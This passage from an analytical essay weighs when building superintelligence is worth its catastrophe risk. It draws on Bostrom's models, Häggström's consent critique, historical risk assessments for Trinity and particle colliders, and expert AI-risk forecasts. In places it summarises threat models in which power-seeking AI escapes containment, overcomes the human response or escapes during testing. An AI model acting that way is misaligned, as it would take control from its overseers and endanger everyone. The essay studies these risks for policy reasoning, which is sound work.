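The critic who gave the infertility example also imagines earlier generations reasoning this way. Because they too faced death within a few decades, they would have risked everything on "extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The objection needs some adjustment, because a tiny chance of success justifies only a tiny risk. An alchemist's elixir with a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone 1,400 years would justify an extinction risk of only about one in 30,000. But a 1% chance of success would justify a risk of up to 25%, as calculated earlier. If 20 generations in a row each ran a 25% risk of extinction, humanity would have a 0.3% chance of surviving them all.

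Each generation would have gained on average by its own measure, and nearly everyone alive today would have lost their chance to exist. A firm supporter of the person-affecting view can reply that people who never exist lose nothing. But most of us are glad that our ancestors did not take such gambles, and it is hard to explain why they should have cared about us if we may ignore those who come after us. I think this is the best argument against using the view on its own.

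Bostrom says he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. It may be one component of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", in which different ethical theories share influence over a decision. Working out what each component implies is standard practice in philosophy. His critics answer that the paper often states conclusions without making them conditional on the view, for example when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. Haggstrom calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause". Bostrom accepts that people may well misuse the paper in informal argument.

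Even if everyone agreed to combine the two views, the result would depend on the method. Suppose someone gives the person-affecting view 90% of the weight and the impersonal view 10%, with W = 100,000. Averaging the values gives an effective W of 10,000 and a threshold of 11.9%. Under a weighted vote, the person-affecting view always prevails, and the threshold is 97.1%. Calling the paper one component of a larger view is a fair defence of studying it, but gives little indication of what the larger view would recommend.

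### Consent

Häggström complains that the paper contains nothing about consent, which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". In his own 2025 paper, he explains why consent is difficult here. Each patient can refuse medical treatment, but if each person on Earth could refuse a technology that affects everyone, a single objector could stop it. Häggström accepts that such a rule would halt technological progress. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom he cites, thinks that any weaker rule should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

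He compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The jump also fails under a life-year model, since saving five minutes justifies a risk of only about one in four million for someone with 40 years left. The example is more useful as a point about consent, because AI developers, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

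Bostrom says in the forum discussion that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it. He also expects the real outcome to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. These points are a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but they do not address the complaint about consent.

Not everyone would consent to abstaining, either. A permanent ban would bind a dying patient who would gladly take the risk. A rule that requires a large majority before anyone builds superintelligence therefore gives more protection to people who fear the technology than to people who need it. One argument for such a rule is that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed later, but the reversal would come too late for anyone who died in the meantime.

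If people voted only on expected years of life, consent would be easy to get. If success meant 1,400-year lives, even someone with 80 years left would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 94.3%, so a 90% risk could pass unanimously. If most people would actually refuse a 1% risk, as Haggstrom expects, that is a good reason to ask them.

### How much risk would people accept?

The Schubert survey measured how bad people think extinction would be, not how much risk they would run for a given benefit. In a 2023 proposal that Häggström discusses, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of extinction at which they would still let AI development continue. Aaronson's own is 2%. Häggström says only that his is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

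One person's answer doesn't represent public opinion, but Aaronson's 2% limit is a useful test of the model. For someone who counted only their own 40 remaining years, 2% would be the right limit if success added about ten months of life. If success brought 1,400-year lives, 2% would be right at a W of 66,600. Aaronson himself accepts a 2% risk because he thinks many other things threaten to destroy humanity and he hopes AI will prevent them. Under the earlier rule for background risks, 2% is the right limit for any W if AI would remove a 2% risk and bring no other benefit.

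Häggström prefers to argue for caution without relying on distant generations. He calls appeals to them an impractical detour when an AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for a single product. Ordinary causes kill that many people in just over an hour, so the figure alone can't show that the risk is too high for a technology that might prevent most deaths. Someone who wants to limit the risk to a few per cent must either expect much smaller benefits than Bostrom does or value something besides the years of life that people now alive stand to gain or lose.

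Whoever sets a risk limit also needs to state whether it covers each release or all releases combined. Häggström warns that a company that accepts a 2% risk of extinction for one AI model could accept the same risk for the next, and its competitors could do the same. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

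## Estimating the catastrophe probability and comparing it with the threshold

A go/no-go verdict requires comparing an estimate of the risk with the highest risk one would accept. Häggström's double-digit percentage is an estimate of the risk, and Scott Aaronson's 2% is the limit he would accept. Physicists faced this comparison before the first atomic bomb test and again before starting two particle colliders, where the estimated risks were close to zero. Estimates for superintelligence range from single-digit percentages to near certainty, and many of them do not measure the catastrophe probability p.

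### The risk of building now

The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds the technology now, with today's knowledge of how to make it safe. Forecasts are often not conditional on either the timing or the state of safety knowledge.

Barrett and Baum's diagram of routes to catastrophe helps separate the overall risk from the probability to compare with the threshold. Their catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible, someone builds an AI that can improve itself, nobody contains it, people fail to make its goals safe, the AI does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them. A forecast of the overall risk has to allow for all six. The comparison with the threshold leaves out the first two, because the decision to build settles whether someone builds the AI, and if superintelligence is impossible, trying to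 build it brings neither the catastrophe nor the benefit.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Asked for the chance that AI causes extinction this century, she answers 10%. If success would add 15% to the value of people's lives, the threshold p* is 13%. Her answer is below the threshold, but the risk if superintelligence is built is 20%, which is above it, so she should prefer to abstain.

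A long forecasting period can distort the probability estimate in either direction. A forecast to 2100 covers systems built after decades of further safety research, so it may understate the risk of building today. It also covers every release by every developer, so it may overstate the risk of a single launch.

The wording of the outcome also matters, because "existential catastrophe" usually includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. Anyone who uses such an estimate must average F over all the futures the term covers. Some of the best-known published numbers, such as Russell's 1 in 100 million a year, are limits on acceptable risk, like p*, rather than estimates of the actual risk.

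### The Trinity test

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The fear was that nitrogen nuclei in the heated air would fuse and release enough energy to make the nuclei around them fuse too. The physicist Adrian Kent writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that this was probably the first man-made route to global catastrophe that anyone studied seriously.

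Emil Konopinski and two colleagues wrote up the calculations in 1946. They compared the energy a hot region of air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, using the more pessimistic assumption wherever the physics was uncertain. The losses were always larger. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than those then planned could produce such heat, according to their finding quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

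They were less firm at the end, where they thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread but mentioned a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. In the last sentence they called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By then the United States had exploded several atomic bombs.

The report gives no probability. The famous number, three in a million, comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a magazine in 1959. According to Kent, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than that, and calculation put it slightly lower. Inside Science quotes a line from the story saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

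Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure, since nothing in the 1946 report would allow one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about it. Bethe suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Kent still believes that Compton gave Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected her and had every reason to if she was wrong.

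The figure of three in a million is almost worthless as an estimate of p, but it is some evidence of the p* that one senior scientist had in mind. For a person with 40 years left to live, it is the right limit if success is worth about one extra hour of life. Among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people on an average day, so the limit looks strict if the bomb was needed to avoid defeat. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so abstaining no longer risked a Nazi victory, and a limit chosen with that danger in mind should have been lowered.

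### Colliders and very small benefits

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical form of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of the same matter until it had consumed the Earth.

Two groups of physicists examined the danger, one for Brookhaven and one at the European laboratory CERN. The Brookhaven panel found that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Both groups also looked at nature, where cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions. The Moon has survived them for 4.5 billion years, and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. From this evidence, the CERN group calculated that the risk over RHIC's planned ten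 years was below one in 50 million. The Brookhaven panel's limits ranged from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were.

At first, both groups treated these limits as reassuring on their own. The CERN group wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk equalled their limit, a run that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven panel's first draft said a limit of one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but the panel removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

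Kent's main criticism comes from multiplying the risk of catastrophe by the world's population. With six billion people alive, a risk of one in 50 million means 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 means 60,000. He argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and guesses that most people would have accepted fewer than about ten deaths. The head of the CERN panel called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replies that a cautious society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. He uses British rules on nuclear waste to derive a risk limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, or about one in 10²² if future generations count equally.

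These figures are far smaller than Bostrom's 97%, but they come from the same formula. When R is slightly above 1, p* is almost exactly R − 1, the proportional gain. A risk of one in 50 million shortens the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about 25 seconds. To justify that risk, RHIC would have had to give every person on Earth a benefit worth at least 25 seconds of life, even though most of them would never hear of its results.

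Kent calls the published figures upper bounds on the risk, which may well be zero. A bound below p* is therefore enough to justify going ahead, but a bound above p* does not settle whether to proceed.

The American judge Richard Posner weighed RHIC's risks and benefits in dollars in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, and the legal scholar Eric Johnson sets out the calculation in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Posner valued the scientific benefits at $2.1 billion over ten years, using a yearly figure he admitted he had "plucked" out of the air, and put the costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a risk of one in 10 million per year, or one in a million in total, and a loss from extinction of $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss is then $500 million, which is $100 million more than the net benefit. The threshold p* is $0.4 billion divided by $500 trillion, or 0.8 in a million.

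Johnson objects that slightly different guesses reverse the result. He raises the benefits to $3 billion, lowers the value of a life from Posner's $50,000 to $35,000, and finds a gain of $1.1 billion. His loss figure appears to leave out Posner's doubling for future lives, but including it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. He also rejects the $50,000 figure. Studies of dangerous jobs put the value of a life nearer $5 million, and Posner cut it a hundredfold on the theory that people would pay disproportionately little to avoid tiny risks. Johnson answers that a life is not worth less because it is less likely to end. He is right for any model of this kind, because it already multiplies the loss by its probability, and reducing the loss as well would count its improbability twice.

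The thresholds below are arithmetic from the two authors' inputs. The first row includes the doubling for future lives.

| Assumptions | Loss from extinction | p* over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's benefits, $35,000 a life | $350 trillion | 3.7 in a million |
| Posner's benefits, $50,000 a life | $500 trillion | 0.8 in a million |
| Posner's benefits, $5 million a life | $30 quadrillion | 1 in 75 million |
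| Posner's benefits, six billion people for five billion years | $3.87 septillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The CERN group's bound of one in 50 million is below the first two thresholds and above the others. Posner reached his "no" by assuming a risk 50 times as high. At the CERN bound, running the machine would have been justified on his own valuation of life, but not quite justified on the valuation economists normally use. Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in such a case. It does at least show that the disagreement is mostly over the value of lives and hardly at all over the value of physics. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) similarly finds the framework thin and unevenly applied, but accepts that these risks deserve more attention.

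### Can anyone know that a risk is one in a billion?

As the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN neared completion, concern shifted to microscopic black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a long safety analysis in 2008 that found no significant risk but gave no probability. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

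A number that small would be far below any threshold in the table, if we could believe it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

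where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is a thousand times the reported risk. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would leave the total at one in a million. Against Posner's threshold of 0.8 in a million, the reported risk passes easily and the corrected one narrowly fails.

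A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals estimating that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Weapons physicists have made such mistakes even with lives at stake. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, Los Alamos designers overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

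Physicists have repeatedly revised their arguments that colliders are safe. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes, but two years later theorists showed that the LHC might. Physicists then said that any such black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory questioned that in 2004. Johnson takes these reversals as a reason to distrust the latest assurance. The RHIC report also failed to account for the fact that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. This gap went unnoticed for five years while the machine ran. Max Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it in 2005 and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

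The weak point in the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what it is. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and each time an argument for collider safety failed, physicists found another that supported the same answer. This suggests that the chance is well below one half, but a handful of cases can't show that it is below one in a thousand. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety report had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, P(X | not A) would have to be under 0.15% to stay within that limit. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but that was very likely under any of these estimates.

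Critics worry that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that independent arguments help, since all of them would have to fail together. Giddings and Mangano offered three: black holes should evaporate, any that did not should be unable to shed their electric charge, and if they could, dense stars would already have been destroyed. Having several such arguments is a better reason for confidence than any single probability estimate, however small.

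### Estimates for AI

The correction matters much less for superintelligence, because the risk estimates are not tiny. Adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes almost no difference. But the same formula lowers the estimate for people who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% risk, there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 20% if it is. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 20% = 91.1%. This is below the 97.1% threshold for undiscounted 1,400-year lives, so the doubt changes the verdict from abstaining to building.

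One set of expert estimates shows how hard it is to get p from a forecast. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model built on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The user enters a probability for each step towards disaster, with 2070 as the usual deadline. AI that can plan strategically at or above human level must be feasible, and people must have strong incentives to build it. Versions that seek power against their makers' wishes must be much easier to build than safe ones, and people must deploy them anyway. These systems must cause a global catastrophe, overcome the human response, and destroy or severely curtail humanity's potential.

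Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked AI safety researchers to review the report and give their own numbers. Their median answers imply a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe. A curve fitted to the answers suggests that about 10% of such experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. The reviewers answered in August 2022, so their estimates predate four years of rapid progress. They were also a small group who had already thought hard about the danger, and a few rejected the breakdown into steps.

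These percentages include the chance that such AI turns out to be infeasible or that nobody has much reason to build it. To find the risk of building it, we divide by the probability of the first two steps. If we assume, for illustration, 70% for feasibility and 80% for strong incentives, that probability is 56%. The median of 9.15% then becomes 16.3%, and 27% becomes 48.2%. The next table compares all four figures with thresholds from earlier sections.

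| What success brings, and to whom | p* | 9% | 16% | 27% | 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400-year lives, future people count, W = 100,000 | 1.3% | abstain | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| Fast growth only, γ = 2 for consumption | 4.9% | abstain | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| 1,400-year lives, future people count, W = 10,000 | 11.9% | build | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| Fast growth and half the deaths, γ = 2 for consumption | 29.0% | build | build | build | abstain |
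| 1,400-year lives, 3% discount rate | 44.2% | build | build | build | abstain |
| 1,400-year lives, no discounting | 97.1% | build | build | build | build |

All the estimates are above the two lowest thresholds and below the highest, while each of the three thresholds in between has estimates on both sides. In each of those three rows, correcting the forecast for the chance that nobody builds the technology changes at least one verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard doom as almost certain, would abstain in the first five rows, and also in the last if they put the risk above 97.1%. The interactive model opens with sample inputs that give a risk of 0.37%, which is below every threshold in the table. Many AI safety specialists would call that figure ultra-optimistic, according to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*.

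The 2070 deadline adds a further uncertainty that division can't remove, because the reviewers were judging systems that people might build at any time over almost half a century. Someone who expects safety research to make good progress could report 9% for the whole period and still believe that building superintelligence this year would be far more dangerous.

Forecasters disagree widely even when they share the evidence. In one exercise, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and specialists in AI risk discussed the subject at length. They agreed on many predictions about AI itself but still disagreed about the danger. The model's builders suspect that the superforecasters were sceptical of abstract, many-step arguments in general. One expert may put a probability at 15% and another put it at 80%, which would be unusual for two meteorologists forecasting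 rain. Because estimates vary this much, the builders doubt that any expected-value calculation using a single combined probability would be credible.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes the opposite view. It notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either, and that risk managers routinely work with experts' rough and contested judgements. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision-maker has to use some probability. This is a sound argument against leaving p out of the decision. But rough estimates support a firm verdict only when they are far from the threshold, and several of the most plausible thresholds for AI are between 10% and 50%.

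### When uncertainty about the risk matters

In a single choice between building now and never building, with no chance to learn more, the spread of possible risks doesn't affect the verdict. If R is known, the average value of building is R × (1 − average p), which depends on the risk only through its mean.

Suppose R is 1.5 and the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 60%. The mean risk is 32.5%, just under the 33.3% threshold. Building is worth 1.5 × 0.675 = 1.0125 ordinary lives, about 1% more than abstaining. The verdict would be the same if everyone agreed that the risk was exactly 32.5%.

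The mean can be quite different from the median that surveys usually report. If nine equally trustworthy experts say 5% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. Someone with a threshold of 11.9% should then abstain, even though nine of the ten estimates favour building. The result is therefore sensitive to the few most worried experts and to who gets invited to answer.

The rule about means also assumes that the risk and the benefit vary independently. But an AI powerful enough to cure ageing may also be more likely to kill everyone. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be weak, with no risk and R = 1.05, or strong, with a 60% risk and R = 3. Multiplying the average benefit by the average chance of survival gives 1.42 ordinary lives. Calculating the expected value of each case and then averaging gives 0.5 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 1.125, so multiplying the averages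 overstates the gain over one ordinary life more than threefold.

Resolving uncertainty about the risk is valuable when it can change the decision. In the earlier example, the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 60%. Suppose a harmless test could reveal which is true. If the risk is 5%, people build, for a value of 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425. If it is 60%, they abstain and keep their ordinary lives, worth 1. The average is 1.2125, which is 0.2 more than building without the test. For someone with 40 years left, the test is worth eight years of life, while building without it adds only six months compared with abstaining.

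An imperfect test can still be useful. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the mean risk to 16% and an alarming one raises it to 49%. People would build after the first and abstain after the second, and the test would add about 12% of an ordinary life. A test that was right only 51% of the time would add nothing, because even an alarming result would leave the mean risk at 33.05%, below the threshold.

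Information has no value in this choice if every possible result leads to the same action. With R = 35, people would build whether the risk is 5% or 60%. With R = 1.04, they would abstain in both cases. A test that distinguishes these two risks has value only when R is between about 1.05 and 2.5, and it is most valuable when the mean risk equals the threshold. Whether the risk is 5% or 60% therefore matters a great deal to someone who expects success to extend lives by half, but not to someone who expects undiscounted lives of 1,400 years and must choose between building now and never building.

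The same reasoning applies to very small risks. Johnson observes that the laws of physics either allow a collider to make a dangerous black hole or they don't, and the probability only expresses our ignorance. With Posner's figures for RHIC and a one-in-a-million chance that physics allows a disaster, the best choice without further evidence is to abandon a project with a net benefit of $400 million. A conclusive test would almost certainly show that the project was safe, so it would have been worth spending nearly $400 million on research that could settle the question. This puts a dollar value on the "further work" that Konopinski and his colleagues recommended. Kent likewise thinks that more theory and some cautious preliminary experiments could have tightened the RHIC bounds considerably before the full machine started.

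All of these values hold only if people would act on a bad result. In the example with R = 1.5, the whole gain comes from stopping when the risk turns out to be 60%. If there were only an even chance that developers would stop, the perfect test would be worth 10% of an ordinary life instead of 20%, and if they would go ahead regardless, it would be worth nothing.

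## When waiting is a third option

A risk below p* means only that building now is better than never building. At a 50% risk of catastrophe in Bostrom's main case, building now gives people 700 years of life on average, compared with 40 if the technology is never built. But if ten more years of safety research would cut the risk to 10%, building after those ten years would give about 990 years. Building today would then be a mistake, even though 50% is far below the p* of 97.1%.

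### A ten-year wait

The calculation keeps Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, so people face a yearly hazard of 2.5% until the technology arrives.

- Chance of surviving the wait: e^(−0.025 × 10) = 0.7788
- Average years lived during the wait: (1 − 0.7788)/0.025 = 8.8
- Expected years after a launch at 10% risk: 0.7788 × 0.9 × 1,400 = 981.3
- Total value of waiting: 8.8 + 981.3 = 990.1
- Value of building now: (1 − p) × 1,400

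Building now is better than waiting only if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 990.1, so p must be below 1 − 990.1/1,400 = 29.3%. Someone who puts the risk at 60% should prefer building now to never building, but should prefer waiting to both.

The threshold also falls in the less extreme cases. It drops from 33.3% to 15.2% if success means 60 years of life, and from 44.2% to 24.4% with 1,400-year lives and a 3% discount rate.

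In this model, 22% of people die during the ten-year wait. Building now is therefore better at any catastrophe risk below 21.5%, even if the research would remove the danger completely.

But 22% is much too high an estimate of how many people would die during a ten-year wait. At today's rate of about 62 million deaths a year, fewer than 8% of the people now alive would die in that time, and the 29.3% threshold would fall to about 16%. The constant hazard overstates early deaths about threefold. This made no difference to the undiscounted now-or-never thresholds, but it matters once people can wait.

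### When to stop waiting

Ten years was an arbitrary choice. Bostrom calculates the best wait by assuming that safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion every year. Let r be the continuous rate of that reduction. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Suppose the risk is now p and people consider waiting a little longer. For each year of delay, they gain one year of ordinary life. The risk also falls by rp, which is worth rp/m₁ years, since 1/m₁ is the length of life after success. Against that, they run a chance m₀ of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − p)/m₁ years it would have given them. They should stop waiting when the cost equals the gain:

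m₀(1 − p)/m₁ = 1 + rp/m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ gives m₀ − m₀p = m₁ + rp, and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is the launch level. People do better to wait if the risk is above it, and should launch at once otherwise. When r is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − m₁/m₀, which is the now-or-never threshold p* of 97.1%. So p* is correct only if waiting would not improve safety.

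The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall from today's level, p₀, to the launch level. That time is (1/r) × ln(p₀/launch level), where r is the continuous annual rate of decline. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year (r = 0.105), and the launch level is 18.6%, the best wait is ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 = 9.4 years. The table gives Bostrom's delays for several cases, with launch levels from the formula.

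| Yearly fall in risk | Launch level | Wait if risk is 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

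(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who recalculated it found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The wait is short when research reduces the risk very quickly, because the danger is soon gone. It is also short when progress is very slow, because another year of research then lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during that year. The wait is longest at rates in between. Starting from a 50% risk, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year.

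If safety research is going badly, the launch level rises, so failure to make the technology safer becomes a reason to launch it. Under the model, at a 50% risk, people should wait nine years if the risk is falling by 10% a year and not at all if it is falling by 1%. This logic is sound for someone who counts only living people's years, because waiting would reduce the risk so slowly, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who uses the model to argue for caution.

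The launch levels are also too high, for the same reason as the 29.3% threshold. In the derivation, m₀ is the chance of dying within the next year, which is about 0.78% for the people now alive. Using that figure lowers the launch level from 69.3% to 39.5% when the risk falls by 1% a year, from 18.6% to 6.2% at 10%, and from 3.4% to 1.0% at 50%. The waits become longer, but by less than you would expect from those figures, because the death rate of the people now alive rises as they age. If ages are spread evenly up to 80 and everyone dies at 80, the best wait from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is 13.6 years instead of 9.4.

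### A bigger benefit hardly helps

A large enough benefit justifies almost any risk in a now-or-never choice, but not when waiting is possible, because those who survive can still get the benefit later. If life after success were endless, the now-or-never threshold would rise from 97.1% to 100%, but the launch level for a risk that falls by 10% a year would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Making life a thousand times better would not raise the launch level further. Its limit, m₀/(m₀ + r), depends only on how fast people die and how fast the risk falls.

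Once delay is possible, it matters much less whether superintelligence would give people 200 years of life or 1,400. The verdict depends more on the rate of safety progress, which is at least as hard to estimate. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year but offers no evidence for any of them.

Discounting makes people more patient if life after success is no better than today's. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% annual discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Some discounted waits are so long that they effectively mean never launching. For a 95% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 783.8 years. At the model's death rate, about 25 of today's eight billion people would live to see the launch.

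Some risk remains at launch even after the best wait. Consider the version with a 3% discount rate, life twice as good and moderate risk aversion over years of life. People who start from a 50% risk launch when it has fallen to 20.6% if progress is 10% a year, and to 4.2% if progress is 50% a year. One commenter points out that, under the models, the best choice is often to launch at a high remaining risk instead of waiting a few decades for it to fall close to zero.

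### Buying safety with money

People can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety. Jones's 2025 simulations treat the date the risk arrives as given, and the best spending until then averages about 8% of GDP. Combining his figures with Bostrom's model gives a rough estimate of how much waiting such spending could replace. In Jones's baseline, spending one year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk. Research that cuts the risk by 10% a year would take 2.7 years to do the same, during which about 170 million people would die at today's rate. The comparison is only illustrative, because Jones's baseline starts from a 1% risk, and nobody knows whether money would work as well against a risk of 50%.

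Faster research raises life expectancy more than a well-chosen launch date does. For people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting the best length of time raises life expectancy from 700 years to 910. If extra funding made the risk fall by 50% a year instead, the best wait would be less than four years and life expectancy would be 1,231 years.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom doubts that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Before anyone has a superintelligent system, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once one exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

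In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. If the system already exists today, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when progress slows down. In the simple formula, a slowdown from 25% to 5% a year raises the launch level from 7.8% to 31.8%, so a risk that justified waiting just before the slowdown can be low enough to accept just after it.

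This is the basis for Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is ten years away, the risk is 20%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until the system exists. He finds that if people could choose both the pace of development and the length of the pause, they should build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

By the end of that pause, the risk would be 10.5%. If people developed the system at the ordinary pace and launched it without a pause, the risk after ten years would be 12%. But if they hurried and then failed to pause, they would launch at a risk of 20%. A commenter compares the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. It depends on people stopping when the system is finished, its benefits are within reach and their competitors are close behind.

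The plan also assumes that a finished system is harmless until somebody launches it. If the system could escape or do serious damage during testing, part of the risk would come before the pause, and hurrying would look worse. I find the windfall plausible, since engineers generally learn more from a real machine than from a model of one. But the advice to hurry depends on the 70% rate, which is made up.

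### Delay and the long future

On the impersonal view, a few years' delay costs very little, and the threshold for building now moves close to the risk that would remain after waiting. Let W again be the value of future people's lives, in years per person now alive, and assume that a ten-year wait leaves it unchanged. Building now is worth (1 − p)(1,400 + W), and building after ten years at a 10% risk is worth 990.1 + 0.9W. The threshold is

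p = 1 − (990.1 + 0.9W)/(1,400 + W)

With W at zero, this is again 29.3%. It falls to 21.2% at W = 1,000, 12.4% at W = 10,000 and 10.3% at W = 100,000. The now-or-never thresholds for those three nonzero values of W were 56.7%, 11.9% and 1.3%. So the option to wait matters most to people who give future generations little or moderate weight. Someone with W at 100,000 would not build at a 10% risk under either rule, unless success also improved the long run.

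Bostrom now summarises his 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would remove 1% of it, which is no more than the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk.

This matters even if people adopt the impersonal view only in part. The commenter who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. At a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for living people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and extends the wait to 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. Every launch date in the table becomes at least four years later, but in the row with no safety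 progress the sacrifice would achieve nothing.

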